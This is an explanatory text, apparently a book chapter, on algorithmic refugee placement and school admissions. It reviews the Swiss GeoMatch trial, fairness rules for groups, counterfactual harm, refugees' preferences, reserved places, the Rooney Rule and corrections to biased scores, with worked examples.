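Bansak and colleagues report 30 corrected estimates across ten variations. All are positive, from 1.6 to 20.7 points, but six have intervals that extend below zero. The 30 estimates also share much of the same data, so they are far from independent tests.

The corrected estimates often match or exceed the models' own, which is good evidence against a false gain as large as the one in the simulation. The researchers suggest that their models pull predictions towards the average and so underestimate the best matches. But the intervals are too wide to establish the size of the gain. On the original data, the simplest method's interval runs from a very slight loss to a gain of almost 29 points. The method also assumes that past placements were unrelated to refugees' prospects once the characteristics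 in the data are accounted for. The researchers base this assumption on their own checks and on conversations with the agency.

### The Swiss trial

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems because it compares people who actually lived in the places that each procedure chose. In a Swiss trial, officers entered each eligible case into software that randomly assigned it to one of two procedures. GeoMatch recommended a canton for half of the cases. For the others, the software drew a canton at random from the available places, which resembles normal Swiss practice. Eligible cases had already received protection and had no family or medical reason to live in a particular canton. Neither the officers nor the refugees knew which procedure had produced a recommendation.

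The researchers also split each canton's places for each nationality group into two equal sets, one for the GeoMatch group and one for the comparison group. If both groups had shared the same places, GeoMatch could have filled those in cantons with plenty of jobs and left worse ones for the comparison group. With separate quotas, both groups went to the same cantons in almost the same proportions. Any gain must therefore have come from better matches between people and cantons.

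Officers followed about 97 per cent of the recommendations, and they followed the random ones just as often as GeoMatch's. When they overruled a recommendation, the reason was often family ties or medical needs. Their power to overrule therefore protected people with needs the software didn't account for, but it did not serve as a check on the quality of the predictions.

Bansak and colleagues analysed the first 2,000 cases with complete records for three years.

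| Outcome | Comparison group | Effect of GeoMatch, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of months in work over three years | 22.3% | +2.2 | 0.05 to 4.33 |
| At least one adult in work after 36 months | 47.7% | +5.2 | 1.1 to 9.2 |
| At least one adult held the same job for six months | 40.2% | +5.6 | 1.5 to 9.6 |
| At least one adult worked at any time | 60.9% | +2.3 | −1.6 to 6.1 |

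The main result, in the first row, means that the average adult worked about 8.8 of the 36 months instead of 8.0, a relative gain of 10 per cent. The interval barely excludes zero. When the researchers counted each adult separately instead of averaging within families, the estimate was 1.95 points and the interval ran from −0.1 to 4.0.

The second and third rows show larger gains, but they deserve less weight because the researchers had not named these outcomes in their plan. They registered the plan in March 2023, three years after the trial began but before they received any employment data. Still, the results form a coherent pattern, in which GeoMatch seems to have helped people keep jobs more than it helped them find a first one.

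The two groups in the Swiss trial had almost the same employment rate throughout the first year and differed only later. The trial therefore offers little support for tools designed to raise employment 90 days after arrival, as the American ones are. An early effect is more plausible in the United States, however, because agencies there push refugees to take a job as soon as possible, whereas refugees in Switzerland start work slowly.

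The 2018 backtest predicted a gain of 11 percentage points in employment in Switzerland. The closest figure from the trial, for individual adults after 36 months, is 4.6 points. The relative gains differ much more, at 73 per cent in the backtest and about 10 per cent in the trial, mainly because 45 per cent of the trial's comparison group were employed, compared with 15 per cent in the backtest. The winner's curse may explain some of the shortfall, but the trial also tested a weaker version of the tool. The backtest had no nationality quotas and placed a whole year's arrivals at once. The trial's model had no data on people's education, occupation, work history or command of the local language, because the Swiss register does not record them.

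The gain may still be worth having because the tool costs little. Each adult in the GeoMatch group worked an estimated 0.7 extra months over three years, and the researchers value a month of work at 1,950 Swiss francs in lower support payments and higher taxes. Assuming the tool costs 50 francs per adult, they calculate that it returns 27 times its cost. That ratio excludes development costs and uses the estimate for individual adults, which is compatible with no gain. It also does not account for the possibility that a refugee who finds work takes a job somebody else would have had.

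The people who ran the trial had also built the tool. Bansak and Jens Hainmueller developed GeoMatch's core algorithm, Bansak and Paulson designed its rule for sequential arrivals, and Bansak and Hainmueller, with Dominik Hangartner, did the statistical analysis. They declare no competing interests and received no payment from the Swiss government. Random assignment, blinding and employment records from employers left them little room to influence the main result, but they had more freedom in choosing the additional outcomes. An independent team that wanted to check the analysis would have to apply to the Swiss authorities for the data. A trial in another country would be more informative. The Swiss sample was 84 per cent male and mostly Afghan or Turkish, with an average age of 28.

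### Predictions from an earlier labour market

The trial began two months before Switzerland closed its shops and restaurants because of Covid-19. GeoMatch had no detectable effect for people placed in 2020 and 2021, and the published figures imply an average effect very slightly below zero. For those placed in 2022 and 2023, it raised the share of months spent in work by 3.9 percentage points, with an interval from 1.1 to 6.7.

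Bansak and colleagues attribute this result to training data that reflected outdated economic conditions. Many refugees in Switzerland start out working in restaurants and hotels. A model trained on earlier years could still assign someone to a canton where similar refugees used to find hotel work, even though the hotels there had stopped hiring.

The trial offers some support for this. A shortage of jobs alone could not easily explain the result, because the comparison group worked for about the same share of months in both periods. The models' rankings, however, were less useful during the pandemic. GeoMatch placed people in cantons near the top of their predicted rankings throughout the trial, but during the pandemic those in their highest-ranked cantons did no better than those in cantons somewhat lower down. Later, people in higher-ranked cantons did better.

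The explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers warned in their plan that the pandemic might weaken the predictions, but they did not plan to compare these two periods. The difference between the periods could also be due to chance (*P* = 0.039 with statistical adjustments and 0.070 without). By 2022, the newest complete records in the training data covered months of the pandemic, yet the recommendations worked, perhaps because older records outweighed the newer ones.

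The software could not detect the problem in time. Its models predicted a gain in both periods, so an official who looked only at the predictions would have thought the tool was working. The agency retrained the models about every three months, but they predicted employment over three years, so in January 2021 only people placed before 2018 had complete records. Each retraining added data only about people who had arrived at least three years earlier.

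With a shorter target, agencies could update a model sooner. American agencies learn within months whether a refugee has found work. In the Swiss data behind the 2018 paper, people with a job at the end of their first year were 43 percentage points more likely to have one at the end of their third. But a model trained on early jobs may favour places where people quickly find work that doesn't last. An agency could keep the three-year target and use early employment only as a warning, checking every few months whether people in their highest-ranked locations were finding work more often than others.

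## Which refugees gain from employment-based placement

Matching raised average employment in the Swiss trial, but an average can rise while some people do worse than before. A program that maximises total employment gives places in the best towns to the people whose placement there raises that total most. They are often people who would have found work fairly easily anyway.

### Correct predictions, unequal results

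In a two-location example from Freund and colleagues, members of group A have a 0.9 chance of work in Location 1 and 0.7 in Location 2, while members of group B have chances of 0.2 and 0.1. Total employment is highest when all of group B goes to Location 2, because Location 1 raises an A member's chance of work by 20 percentage points and a B member's by only 10. In relative terms, however, B members benefit more from Location 1, which doubles their chance of work and raises an A member's by less than a third.

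The same thing happens whenever a person's chance of work is her own employability θ multiplied by the town's desirability *d*. Suppose one refugee is more employable than another (θ₁ > θ₂) and one town is better (*d*₁ > *d*₂). Sending the more employable refugee to the better town beats the opposite arrangement by

(θ₁*d*₁ + θ₂*d*₂) − (θ₁*d*₂ + θ₂*d*₁) = (θ₁ − θ₂)(*d*₁ − *d*₂),

which is always positive. The program therefore sends the people with the weakest prospects to the weakest towns.

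Real predictions are less simple, because some towns suit some people particularly well. The conflict is greater when refugees do best in the same towns. Predictions for different cases have an average correlation across towns of 0.76 in the American data that Freund and colleagues used, compared with 0.46 in the Dutch data.

### Choosing a minimum for each group

Under the approach introduced earlier, the program maximises total employment while trying to keep each group's average chance of work above a minimum. Freund and colleagues study three rules for setting that minimum.

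- Under the random rule, each group must do at least as well as it would under random placement. Since many countries in effect placed refugees at random before, this stops a group from losing out when an algorithm takes over.
- Under proportional optimisation, each group notionally gets a share of every location in proportion to its size. Its minimum is the best average it could reach by arranging its own members within that share.
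- Under the maximin rule, every group has the same minimum, set as high as the places allow.

Proportional optimisation sets a higher minimum for a group than the random rule does when the group's members suit different places. Suppose a group has ten welders, who each have a 0.6 chance of finding work in Port and 0.2 in Spa, and ten nurses, who each have a 0.2 chance in Port and 0.6 in Spa. If each town has ten places, random placement gives the group an average chance of 0.4, while sending the welders to Port and the nurses to Spa gives 0.6. In the earlier two-location example, all members of a group have the same chances in each location, so the two rules give B the same minimum.

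The maximin rule helps B more in that example, but it protects no group if one group has no chance of work anywhere, because the highest minimum that every group can reach is then zero. The random rule is easier to defend to the public, but it would allow one group to receive all the gains from matching as long as the others lost nothing.

### Results by origin, age and education

The researchers tested these rules on 1,175 American cases from 2016, grouped by country of origin, and 1,543 Dutch cases, grouped by age or by education. They drew 50 simulated years of arrivals from each set of records. For most groups, a program that considered only total employment still met the random rule. The exceptions were some small nationality groups in the United States. This suggests that the outcome in the two-location example is possible but not typical.

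There were more shortfalls under the stricter rules. In the Netherlands, the two oldest of ten age groups fell furthest below the maximin minimum, as did the third-lowest of seven education levels. Younger people had better prospects and more to gain from careful matching, because their chances depended more on where they went. In the United States, one nationality with more than 100 arrivals missed its proportional minimum in all 50 simulated years, reaching 82 per cent of it on average. Freund and colleagues identify the nationalities only by number, so the results don't show which one this was.

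Random placement was no fairer. It often left groups below the stricter minimums, and far fewer refugees found jobs. If an agency gave up matching in order to protect older refugees, it would probably not help them much.

### Meeting the minimums as refugees arrive

The program can account for later arrivals by subtracting an amount from a family's score for a place those arrivals are likely to need. Freund and colleagues' first algorithm also multiplies the scores of any group that would otherwise miss its minimum.

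In the two-location example, if Location 1 has a charge of 0.15 and Location 2 has none, a member of A scores 0.75 for Location 1 and 0.70 for Location 2 after the charge, so she goes to Location 1. A member of B scores 0.05 and 0.10, so she goes to Location 2. Multiplying B's original scores of 0.20 and 0.10 by 2.5 gives 0.50 and 0.25, and the charge rises to 0.22 because more people are competing for Location 1. After the new charge, B's scores are 0.28 and 0.25 and A's are 0.68 and 0.70, so the two groups swap places. Location 1 was already the better town for a member of B before the charge, and the multiplier makes her advantage there large enough to outweigh it.

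This works well for large groups because their good and bad placements average out. Suppose a group's minimum is 0.30 and each member is equally likely to get a place worth 0.20 or 0.40. In a group of 100, the average will almost certainly be close to 0.30. In a group of two, both members get the worse place a quarter of the time. Small groups also suffer more if a member arrives late in the year, when the suitable towns are full. Twelve of the 26 nationalities in the American data had only a handful of cases.

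The second algorithm therefore keeps a running count for each group. Suppose four people are due from a country whose minimum is 0.30, so their chances must add up to 1.20. The first two got places with a chance of 0.20 each, and the best towns offer members of this group 0.45. If the third person took an ordinary place with a chance of 0.25, the fourth would need 0.55, which no town offers. The algorithm instead sends the third person to one of the best towns, so the fourth needs only 0.35. It also holds back some capacity in every location for groups at risk of missing their minimums, so that such a place still exists in November. In the tests, holding back one place per location was enough.

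The researchers also ran the algorithms on the real 2016 arrivals in their original order, using forecasts based on 2015 data. The table shows predicted employment under maximin, the fairness rule that reduced it most, as a share of what a planner with perfect foresight and no fairness rule could have achieved.

| | Netherlands, by education | Netherlands, by age | United States, by origin |
|---|---|---|---|
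| Random placement | 46% | 46% | 67% |
| Total employment only | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| With multipliers | 94% | 96% | 91% |
| With multipliers and reserved capacity | 94% | 93% | 89% |

Protecting the groups lowered the employment rate by at most three percentage points, and under the random rule it lowered the rate by almost nothing. In the two-location example, the maximin rule reduces total employment by a tenth. The real reduction is smaller partly because two refugees can often swap towns with little effect on total employment. If one refugee has a 0.70 chance of finding work in the first town and 0.40 in the second, and the other has chances of 0.68 and 0.39, moving the first refugee to the second town and the other to the first lowers expected jobs by 0.01 but raises the other refugee's chance by 0.29.

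Those results assume that the predictions are correct. For a nationality with four arrivals a year, there is little data to train the model, and the predicted employment in the town that looks best for them is especially likely to be too high. A small group can therefore reach its minimum in predicted employment while its actual employment falls below that minimum.

The method also puts each person in a single group. An agency that protected older refugees and refugees with little schooling separately could still fail older women with little schooling. Families are harder to group because their members may belong to different groups but have to live in the same place. In the tests, each family was grouped by the main applicant's age or education.

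### Equal gains or more weight for the worse off

A group's average result depends partly on its prospects before placement. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Fairness, and the Distribution of Impact*, Bansak and Martén (2024) propose comparing how much each group gains from the algorithm, measured as the average difference between its members' expected outcomes under the new placement and under the old. If the old procedure in the two-location example was random, maximising employment raises A's average by 0.10 and lowers B's by 0.05. A policy maker then decides how large a difference between the groups' gains is acceptable.

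They apply this measure to male and female refugees in Sweden, and extend it to outcomes that the algorithm doesn't target, such as skill development. The measure directly shows whether an algorithm favours one sex. But equal gains leave existing gaps unchanged. If 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women would have worked anyway, and both rates rise by five points, women are still 20 points behind.

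Körtner and Bach (2026), in *Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching*, avoid groups altogether and give more weight to people with poor prospects. If μ is a person's predicted chance of work in the place she is sent to, their program maximises the sum of

μ^(1−ε) / (1 − ε)

over everyone, or the sum of log μ if ε is 1. With ε at zero, this is ordinary total-benefit assignment. As ε rises, a small improvement counts for more when the person's chance is low. With ε at 1, it counts nine times as much for someone at 0.1 as for someone at 0.9.

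In the two-location example, the program switches from putting all of B in the worse location to putting all of B in the better one when ε passes about 0.4. Real refugees vary more, so the change would normally be gradual, but officials ought to see the resulting placements before they choose ε. Körtner and Bach tested the idea on data about Swiss job seekers, not refugees. The method moved gains towards people with worse prospects and moderately reduced the average gain. They warn that the average gain could fall further wherever people with good prospects benefit most from a change of place.

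### What a count of jobs leaves out

All of these remedies still measure advantage by employment. A refugee who can't work because of illness, age or caring duties has a predicted chance close to zero in every town. Moving her has almost no effect on the total, so the program sends her wherever a place is left. Even a very large ε can't help if her chance is equally low everywhere. Officials can rule out towns that lack a service she needs, but the program doesn't account for hospital quality when choosing among the rest.

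Carers face a further disadvantage where each family member takes up a place, as in Annie MOORE. A single mother with three children takes four places, so placing the family in a promising town is justified only if she would gain about as much there as four single refugees combined.

Counting jobs also gives a short cleaning contract the same weight as a skilled permanent post. The Swiss trial offers some reassurance about job stability. Bansak and colleagues estimate that GeoMatch raised the share of cases in which an adult had an open-ended contract at three years by 4.5 percentage points, with an interval from 0.5 to 8.4. They had not named this outcome in their plan. The Swiss register also doesn't record wages, so the trial can't show whether the jobs paid well or used people's skills. Employment at 90 days, the outcome used to train an American model, is an even weaker guide to pay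 or use of skills.

Safety and friendship affect the predictions only if they affect employment. Residents' hostility lowers a town's score if it keeps refugees out of work, but not if it merely makes them afraid to go out. In *Unintended Impacts of Automation for Integration*, Kappenberger, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues simulated refugee placement in Germany. They used survey data on 6,312 refugees to predict whether a person was in work or training and how often that person spent time with Germans and with people of other nationalities. Employment and social contact had a correlation of only 0.23, so employment is a weak predictor of social contact.

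The simulation compared Germany's near-random distribution with algorithms designed to improve either employment or social contact. Algorithmic placement could improve both overall, which suggests that gains in employment need not reduce social contact. However, the gains differed between regions and groups of refugees, and could widen existing inequalities. These results are tentative because the employment model was poor at identifying the people who had work.

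Kappenberger and colleagues also let each year's placements change the communities that later refugees joined. This matters because compatriots can help a newcomer find work. Research they cite found that refugees in places with larger communities of compatriots were more likely to be employed at first, but they invested less in their skills, which later reduced that advantage. A model based only on first jobs would not account for this later reduction.

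### Who gained in the Swiss trial

The trial measured real outcomes, so it could in principle show who gained. Bansak and colleagues compared the whole distribution of months worked, not just the average. At almost every level of employment, the GeoMatch group did as well as the comparison group or better. Among people placed in 2022 and 2023, 34.4 per cent of GeoMatch cases had no work in three years, compared with 39.0 per cent of the others. One statistical test showed an overall shift towards more employment (*P* = 0.035). Another showed no sign that the GeoMatch group did worse at any level (*P* = 0.82), although this does not prove that there was no loss.

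A better distribution doesn't mean that each person did better. The figures below are invented.

| Months in work | Old placement | New placement |
|---|---|---|
| Hana | 0 | 22 |
| Idris | 10 | 12 |
| Jamal | 20 | 2 |

From lowest to highest, the results are 0, 10 and 20 months of work under the old placement and 2, 12 and 22 under the new one. Each result in the ranking has risen by two months, yet Jamal has fallen from 20 months to 2. The trial has results for each refugee in only one canton, so it can't show how many people lost months of work as Jamal did.

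The published results divide people only by when they were placed, not by sex, age or origin, although the study could have estimated average effects for such groups. Women made up 16 per cent of the adults, or about 350 people. If their results varied as much as everyone else's, an estimate for women alone would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The average gain for individual adults was about two points, so a loss of that size among women could easily have gone undetected.

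The trial's nationality quotas prevented GeoMatch from raising total employment by sending Afghans as a group to the weakest cantons. They did not similarly protect women, older people or nationalities too small to have their own quota. GeoMatch used sex and age as inputs, so it could have sent women to weaker cantons and given their places in stronger ones to men.

By spreading each nationality evenly, these quotas also keep some refugees from the places where they would do best. Bansak and colleagues cite research in which refugees placed on the side of Switzerland's French–German language border where they knew the language were more than twice as likely to work in their first five years. Minimums like those Freund and colleagues propose would protect a nationality's average outcome without fixing where its members live.

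### Counterfactual harm

Jamal's loss is an example of counterfactual harm, which occurs when a person would have found work under the old placement but doesn't under the algorithm's new one. This can happen even when the new placement offered a better chance of work. Suppose a refugee's chance of finding work is 0.3 in the old town and 0.4 in the new one, and that the two outcomes are independent. She is harmed with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and helped with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.

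Averages show only the difference between the share of cases GeoMatch helped and the share it harmed. After 36 months, 47.7 per cent of cases in the trial's comparison group had an adult in work, and GeoMatch added 5.2 points. Those numbers alone are consistent with GeoMatch harming nobody, or with it harming as many as 47 per cent of cases and helping 52 per cent, though neither extreme is likely.

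Lee, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes*, developed a method for reducing this harm. They consider an algorithm harmful to a pool of refugees as a whole if fewer of them would have found work under its placements than under the old ones. Their method starts from the fact that the total finding work could not have fallen if the algorithm had moved only those who did not find work under the old placements.

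1. For each past pool, the method finds the smallest changes to the predictions that would have made the program leave the successful refugees in place.
2. It trains a neural network on many such pools to estimate what changes a new pool needs, before anyone knows who will find work.
3. The usual program then places the new refugees using the altered predictions.

The researchers could not get real refugee records, which would not have shown how people would have done elsewhere anyway. They therefore invented 5,000 pools of 100 refugees, based on public statistics, and kept 500 of the pools for testing. The model they set out to correct overstated employment by 60 per cent in half of the ten locations and understated it by 60 per cent in the rest.

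| Share of the ideal placements that the old procedure shuffled | Pools harmed with the original predictions | Pools harmed with the altered predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| 50% | 41.0% | 33.9% |
| 75% | 24.8% | 22.9% |
| 100% | 15.6% | 16.0% |

The method helped when past officials had placed people well, because their successes then contained information that the model lacked. It made no difference when past placements were random. Random placement is much closer to reality, at least in Switzerland and in the American records described earlier, where the agency's choices did barely better than chance. Even a program given every refugee's true chances harmed 6 per cent of pools when past placements were random.

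The definition also misses many individual losses. If 20 people in a pool lose jobs they would have had and 25 others gain jobs, Lee and colleagues count no harm. Where the old procedure was a lottery, a refugee doesn't obviously have a claim to the town that one particular draw would have given her. She could more fairly complain if the algorithm lowered her chance of work below its average across the towns the lottery could have chosen. An agency could check that from its predictions for each person, without guessing what would have happened to her elsewhere.

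### Letting refugees state preferences

Refugees know things that registers don't record, such as having a cousin in one town or being afraid to live in another. Apart from narrow legal exceptions such as close family ties, their wishes played no part in placements in either half of the Swiss trial. Only 5.4 per cent of comparison cases included anyone who lived outside the first canton within three years, but this doesn't show that people were content, because the law restricts moves between cantons.

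Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller (2019), in *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching*, propose a compromise between predicted employment and families' preferences. Officials set a minimum for the average predicted employment of all refugees. Families then choose in turn, and each gets the location it likes best among those that still allow the minimum to be met.

| Chance of work | Port | Mill | Lake |
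|---|---|---|---|
| Samir | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Nadia | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Omar | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Samir wants Mill. If he goes there, the best arrangement for the others is Nadia in Port and Omar in Lake, which gives the three of them 1.1 expected jobs in total, an average of 0.37. If the minimum average is 0.35, Samir can have Mill. If it is 0.40, he has to go to Port, because sending him to Lake would also give an average of 0.37. He can't gain by lying about his preferences, because his list doesn't affect which towns are open to him when his turn comes.

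In a test on refugees who arrived in the United States in 2016, setting the highest possible minimum for predicted employment gave a predicted rate of 52 per cent, about 53 per cent above the actual rate, but only 15 per cent of families got one of their top three locations. Lower minimums gave more families a place they liked. Each further step towards maximum employment reduced the match with families' preferences by more than the last.

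This trade-off is uncertain, partly because nobody had asked these refugees what they wanted. The researchers inferred their preferences from which earlier refugees had moved away, but a family may stay in a town it dislikes because it can't afford to leave. The researchers tried to correct for this, but acknowledge that they can't fully separate the wish to leave from the means to do so using such records. The employment figures are also predictions, which can overstate the benefit of matching, as explained in the previous section. If they do, respecting preferences would reduce actual employment by less than the test suggests.

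*Enabling Trade-offs in Machine Learning-based Matching for Refugee Resettlement* (Olberg and Seuken, 2022) presents two further procedures that let officials decide how much employment to give up for families' preferences. In one, no family can gain by misstating its preferences. The other satisfies preferences better but lacks that protection, so it might reward families who learn to misstate theirs, as Boston's old school system did. In simulations with invented data, both greatly improved families' satisfaction with a small loss of employment.

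Evidence about what refugees want comes from RUTH, a matching system for Ukrainians who needed a sponsor to enter the United States. *Optimizing Sponsored Humanitarian Parole* (2023) reports that their preferred locations were diverse. This is encouraging because a matching procedure can satisfy more people when they don't all want the same city. The paper leaves the effect on employment for later research.

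Letting refugees choose where they live would help some of the people whose needs aren't measured by counting jobs. A refugee who can't work adds almost nothing to predicted employment wherever she lives, so letting her choose would barely reduce the total unless she takes a place that would have greatly improved someone else's chance of a job. But how much she benefits depends on when she gets to choose. If families choose in order of arrival, those who come late in the year find the popular towns full. An agency could instead let sick people and single parents choose first. Refugees would also need reliable information, in a language they can read, about towns they have never seen.

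## Reserved places, adjusted scores and lotteries

A refugee agency can protect a group by setting a minimum for its average outcome. Schools and training programmes, which have to decide whom to admit, can set places aside for a group, adjust its members' scores, select within each group separately, or draw lots among qualified applicants. Each method takes places from some applicants, sometimes including members of the group that officials meant to help.

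### Which places to fill first

A school considers members of a named group first for its reserved places. Suppose a school has four places and reserves two for disadvantaged pupils. Six pupils apply: Gita, Hugo, Ines, Jack, Kofi and Lena, in order from highest score to lowest. Hugo, Kofi and Lena are disadvantaged.

| The school first fills | Open places | Reserved places | Disadvantaged pupils admitted |
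|---|---|---|---|
| Open places | Gita, Hugo | Kofi, Lena | 3 |
| Reserved places | Gita, Ines | Hugo, Kofi | 2 |

If the school fills the open places first, Hugo wins one on his score and leaves both reserved places to Kofi and Lena. If it fills the reserved places first, Hugo takes one of them, and Lena loses her place to Ines. A district can therefore change which students get in by changing the order, without changing the number of reserved places it advertises. The order also explains why Boston's priority for children living near a school, described earlier, had so little effect.

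### Why a cap can backfire

A district might instead limit how many advantaged pupils each school admits. Suppose North has two places and South has one. Both schools rank Mark first, Nell second and Pia third. Mark and Nell prefer North, while Pia, who is disadvantaged, prefers South. Without any policy, all three get their first choice.

Now the district allows North only one advantaged pupil. North rejects Nell, who applies to South and displaces Pia, and Pia ends up at North. The cap has moved a disadvantaged pupil into North, as the district wanted, but Pia and Nell are both at schools they like less than before, and nobody has gained.

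The district could instead reserve one of North's places for disadvantaged pupils. Because no disadvantaged pupil applies for it, North can give the place to Nell, and everyone keeps their first choice. According to *Discovering Opportunities in New York City's Discovery Program* (Faenza, Gupta and Zhang, 2022), the economist Fuhito Kojima showed in 2012 that caps could do this kind of harm. Hafalir and colleagues then found in simulations that such harm might be quite common, and proposed reserves as the remedy.

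Reserved places can still hurt some disadvantaged pupils if only some schools have them. An advantaged pupil who loses a place at one school may take a disadvantaged pupil's place at another school that has no reserved places. Hafalir and colleagues proved that no disadvantaged pupil is worse off if every school reserves at least as many places as disadvantaged pupils would have won there without reserves.

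### New York's Discovery Program

Between 2005 and 2016, an average of about 27,000 pupils a year took the test for New York City's eight Specialized High Schools. Disadvantaged pupils made up about 30 per cent of test-takers but received 16 per cent of the offers.

The Discovery Program reserves places for disadvantaged pupils who score slightly below the cut-off. They must attend a high-poverty school and also have a low family income, live in temporary housing or be recent immigrants learning English. They take a three-week summer course, and each school then decides whether to admit them. Stuyvesant admitted every pupil who took its course in 2018. The city later expanded the programme to 20 per cent of places. According to a 2020 Chalkbeat headline that Faenza and colleagues cite, it still enrolled few Black and Hispanic pupils.

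The city fills all the open places at all eight schools before it offers any reserved ones. Suppose there are just two schools, and everyone prefers the better one. The better school has three places, the other has two, and each reserves one. Of six pupils ranked by score, Rosa is third, Sam is fifth and Tess is sixth. These three are disadvantaged, and the other three are advantaged.

1. The two top scorers take the open places at the better school.
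2. Rosa takes the open place at the other school, which makes her ineligible for a reserved place.
3. Sam takes the reserved place at the better school, and Tess takes the one at the other school.

Rosa scored higher than Sam but got a worse school. If she had scored slightly lower, just below the third advantaged pupil, she would have missed the open places and then won the reserved place at the better school.

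Faenza and colleagues applied this procedure to 12 years of real applications, with 20 per cent of places reserved. Each year it created about 950 cases in which a disadvantaged pupil preferred a school that had admitted a lower-scoring disadvantaged pupil. This affected about 650 pupils. Roughly the top 500 disadvantaged pupils tended to get less preferred schools than they would have with no reserved places, while those below them gained. These figures estimate what a 20 per cent reserve would have done in those years, before the city expanded the programme. The researchers found no clear sign that pupils had shortened their lists to exploit the rule.

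They propose that the city assign both kinds of place in a single run of deferred acceptance. Each school would consider a disadvantaged pupil for an open place and then for a reserved one before she moved on to her next choice. Rosa would get the reserved place at the better school and Sam the one at the other, but Tess would get no place. On the New York data, the proposal also admitted fewer disadvantaged pupils than the current procedure for the same number of reserved places. The researchers reply that the city can always reserve more places, but that doing so would never make the current procedure fair to pupils like Rosa.

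They also compared their proposal with filling each school's reserved places first. No disadvantaged pupil did worse under the proposal in any of the 12 years. About 3 per cent of advantaged pupils did worse, mostly by getting a school one or two places lower on their lists.

All this assumes that pupils care which school they attend but not which kind of place they hold. Three weeks of summer classes are a small burden compared with four years at a preferred school, but some pupils may fear the stigma of a reserved place. Faenza and colleagues know of no such stigma in New York, though they say it exists in other systems with reserved places. The city could start asking pupils whether they mind holding a reserved place. If many do, it could let them rank each combination of school and type of place.

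### Reserving a place on a shortlist

A selector can also reserve an interview and leave the final choice open. Since 2002 the National Football League has required teams to interview at least one minority candidate for head coach, a policy known as the Rooney Rule. A residency programme could do the same.

One objection is that a reserved interview may go to a weaker candidate. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, work out when this happens. They assume that potential follows the same Pareto distribution in both groups, and that a committee undervalues every minority applicant by the same proportion. As before, a larger α means fewer people far above the minimum.

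In the extreme case, a committee picks two finalists and ranks every minority applicant below every majority one. Let *z* be the expected potential of the best majority applicant, and let there be *m* minority applicants for each majority applicant. When there are many applicants, the second-best majority applicant has an expected potential of (1 − 1/α)*z*, and the best minority applicant has *m*^(1/α)*z*. Reserving the second interview therefore raises the finalists' average quality if

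*m* > (1 − 1/α)^α.

With α = 2, the second-best majority applicant is worth 0.5*z*. If there are 36 minority applicants for every 100 majority ones, the best minority applicant is worth 0.6*z*, so the rule helps. With only 16, the best is worth 0.4*z*. Below 25 per 100, the rule lowers average quality no matter how biased the committee is.

The average can improve even when most individual changes are for the worse. With 36 per 100, the minority finalist is the stronger of the two only 46 per cent of the time, but sometimes by a very wide margin.

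Few committees are so extreme, and the rule is less likely to help when the bias is milder. With equal numbers in both groups and α = 2, the general formula implies that the committee must undervalue minority applicants by about 46 per cent before the rule produces stronger finalists. With α = 8.9, the figure for New York's test marks, about 12 per cent is enough, because the best applicants are closer together and a small bias often puts them in the wrong order. If the committee has no bias, the rule can only replace a stronger finalist with a weaker one. If a reserved place helps with a given number of finalists, it also helps with one more, so the rule is safer with longer shortlists.

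These results concern a single decision. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (2020) models selectors whose bias changes with the choices they make. When applicants greatly outnumber shortlist places, the model predicts that bias will fall much faster with the rule than without it. If real selectors learn as the model assumes, that would be another reason to reserve an interview.

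### Correcting scores, and what happens if the estimate is wrong

If a school knew that group B's scores were 0.8 times true ability, it could divide them by 0.8. The table uses the earlier example of one school with places for 20 per cent of applicants and two groups of equal ability. The true factor is 0.8 in every row.

| Factor the school assumes | Share of A that gets in | Share of B that gets in |
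|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no correction) | 28.9% | 11.1% |
| 0.9 | 24.7% | 15.3% |
| 0.8 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.7 | 14.7% | 25.3% |

A cautious correction removes part of B's disadvantage, but an excessive one puts A at a disadvantage. If the scores were already accurate, dividing B's by 0.8 would reverse the original unfairness, giving B 28.9 per cent and A 11.1 per cent.

The factor is difficult to estimate, but Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to do it from past choices. Suppose a committee has picked one person a year from equal numbers of minority and majority applicants, and a fifth of those picked were minority applicants. Their method implies that the committee undervalued minority applicants by 50 per cent if α is 2, but by only 14 per cent if α is 8.9. The method also assumes that the groups have equal potential, so it attributes the whole shortfall to bias.

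In *Centralized Selection with Preferences in the Presence of Biases*, Celis, Kumar and colleagues (2024) add that a prejudiced interviewer could score a group so low that no correction based on past data would be large enough.

A single factor also treats everyone in a group alike, so a pupil with years of private tutoring gets the same bonus as one with none. This is the main moral objection to such corrections. The University of Michigan gave minority applicants a fixed 20 points until the Supreme Court struck the system down in 2003.

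### Selecting within groups

A proportional bias doesn't change the correct ranking within each group, so a school can take the best from each group without estimating the bias. With several schools, however, it matters where the groups' shares apply.

Suppose groups A and B each have 180 applicants of equal ability, and B's scores are again 0.8 times ability. North and South have 90 places each, and everyone prefers North.

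| Rule | North | South | No place |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group shares | 60 A, 30 B | 40 A, 50 B | 80 A, 100 B |
| Equal shares overall | 60 A, 30 B | 30 A, 60 B | 90 A, 90 B |
| Equal shares at each school | 45 A, 45 B | 45 A, 45 B | 90 A, 90 B |

Equal shares overall give B ten more places, all at the less popular school. North's intake doesn't change, because the biased scores still decide who goes there. An official who counted only total admissions would miss the remaining bias at North.

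Celis and colleagues propose the rule in the last row, which runs a separate assignment for each group with a proportionate share of every school's places. They prove that in large systems, whatever the size of the bias, the rule gives both groups nearly the same chance of their first choice and admits an intake nearly as able as possible. They tested it on the 2009 entrance scores of 384,977 applicants to the Indian Institutes of Technology, using the 33 courses most in demand and invented preferences, because the data did not include applicants' real ones. The less successful group's rate of getting a first choice was at least 90 per cent of the other group's when shares were set for each course, but at most half when they were set overall.

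The proof holds only if both groups want the same schools in the same proportions. If everyone in group A prefers North and everyone in group B prefers South, fixed shares can send half of each group to a second choice for no benefit. Letting unclaimed places pass to the other group would prevent many of these second-choice placements.

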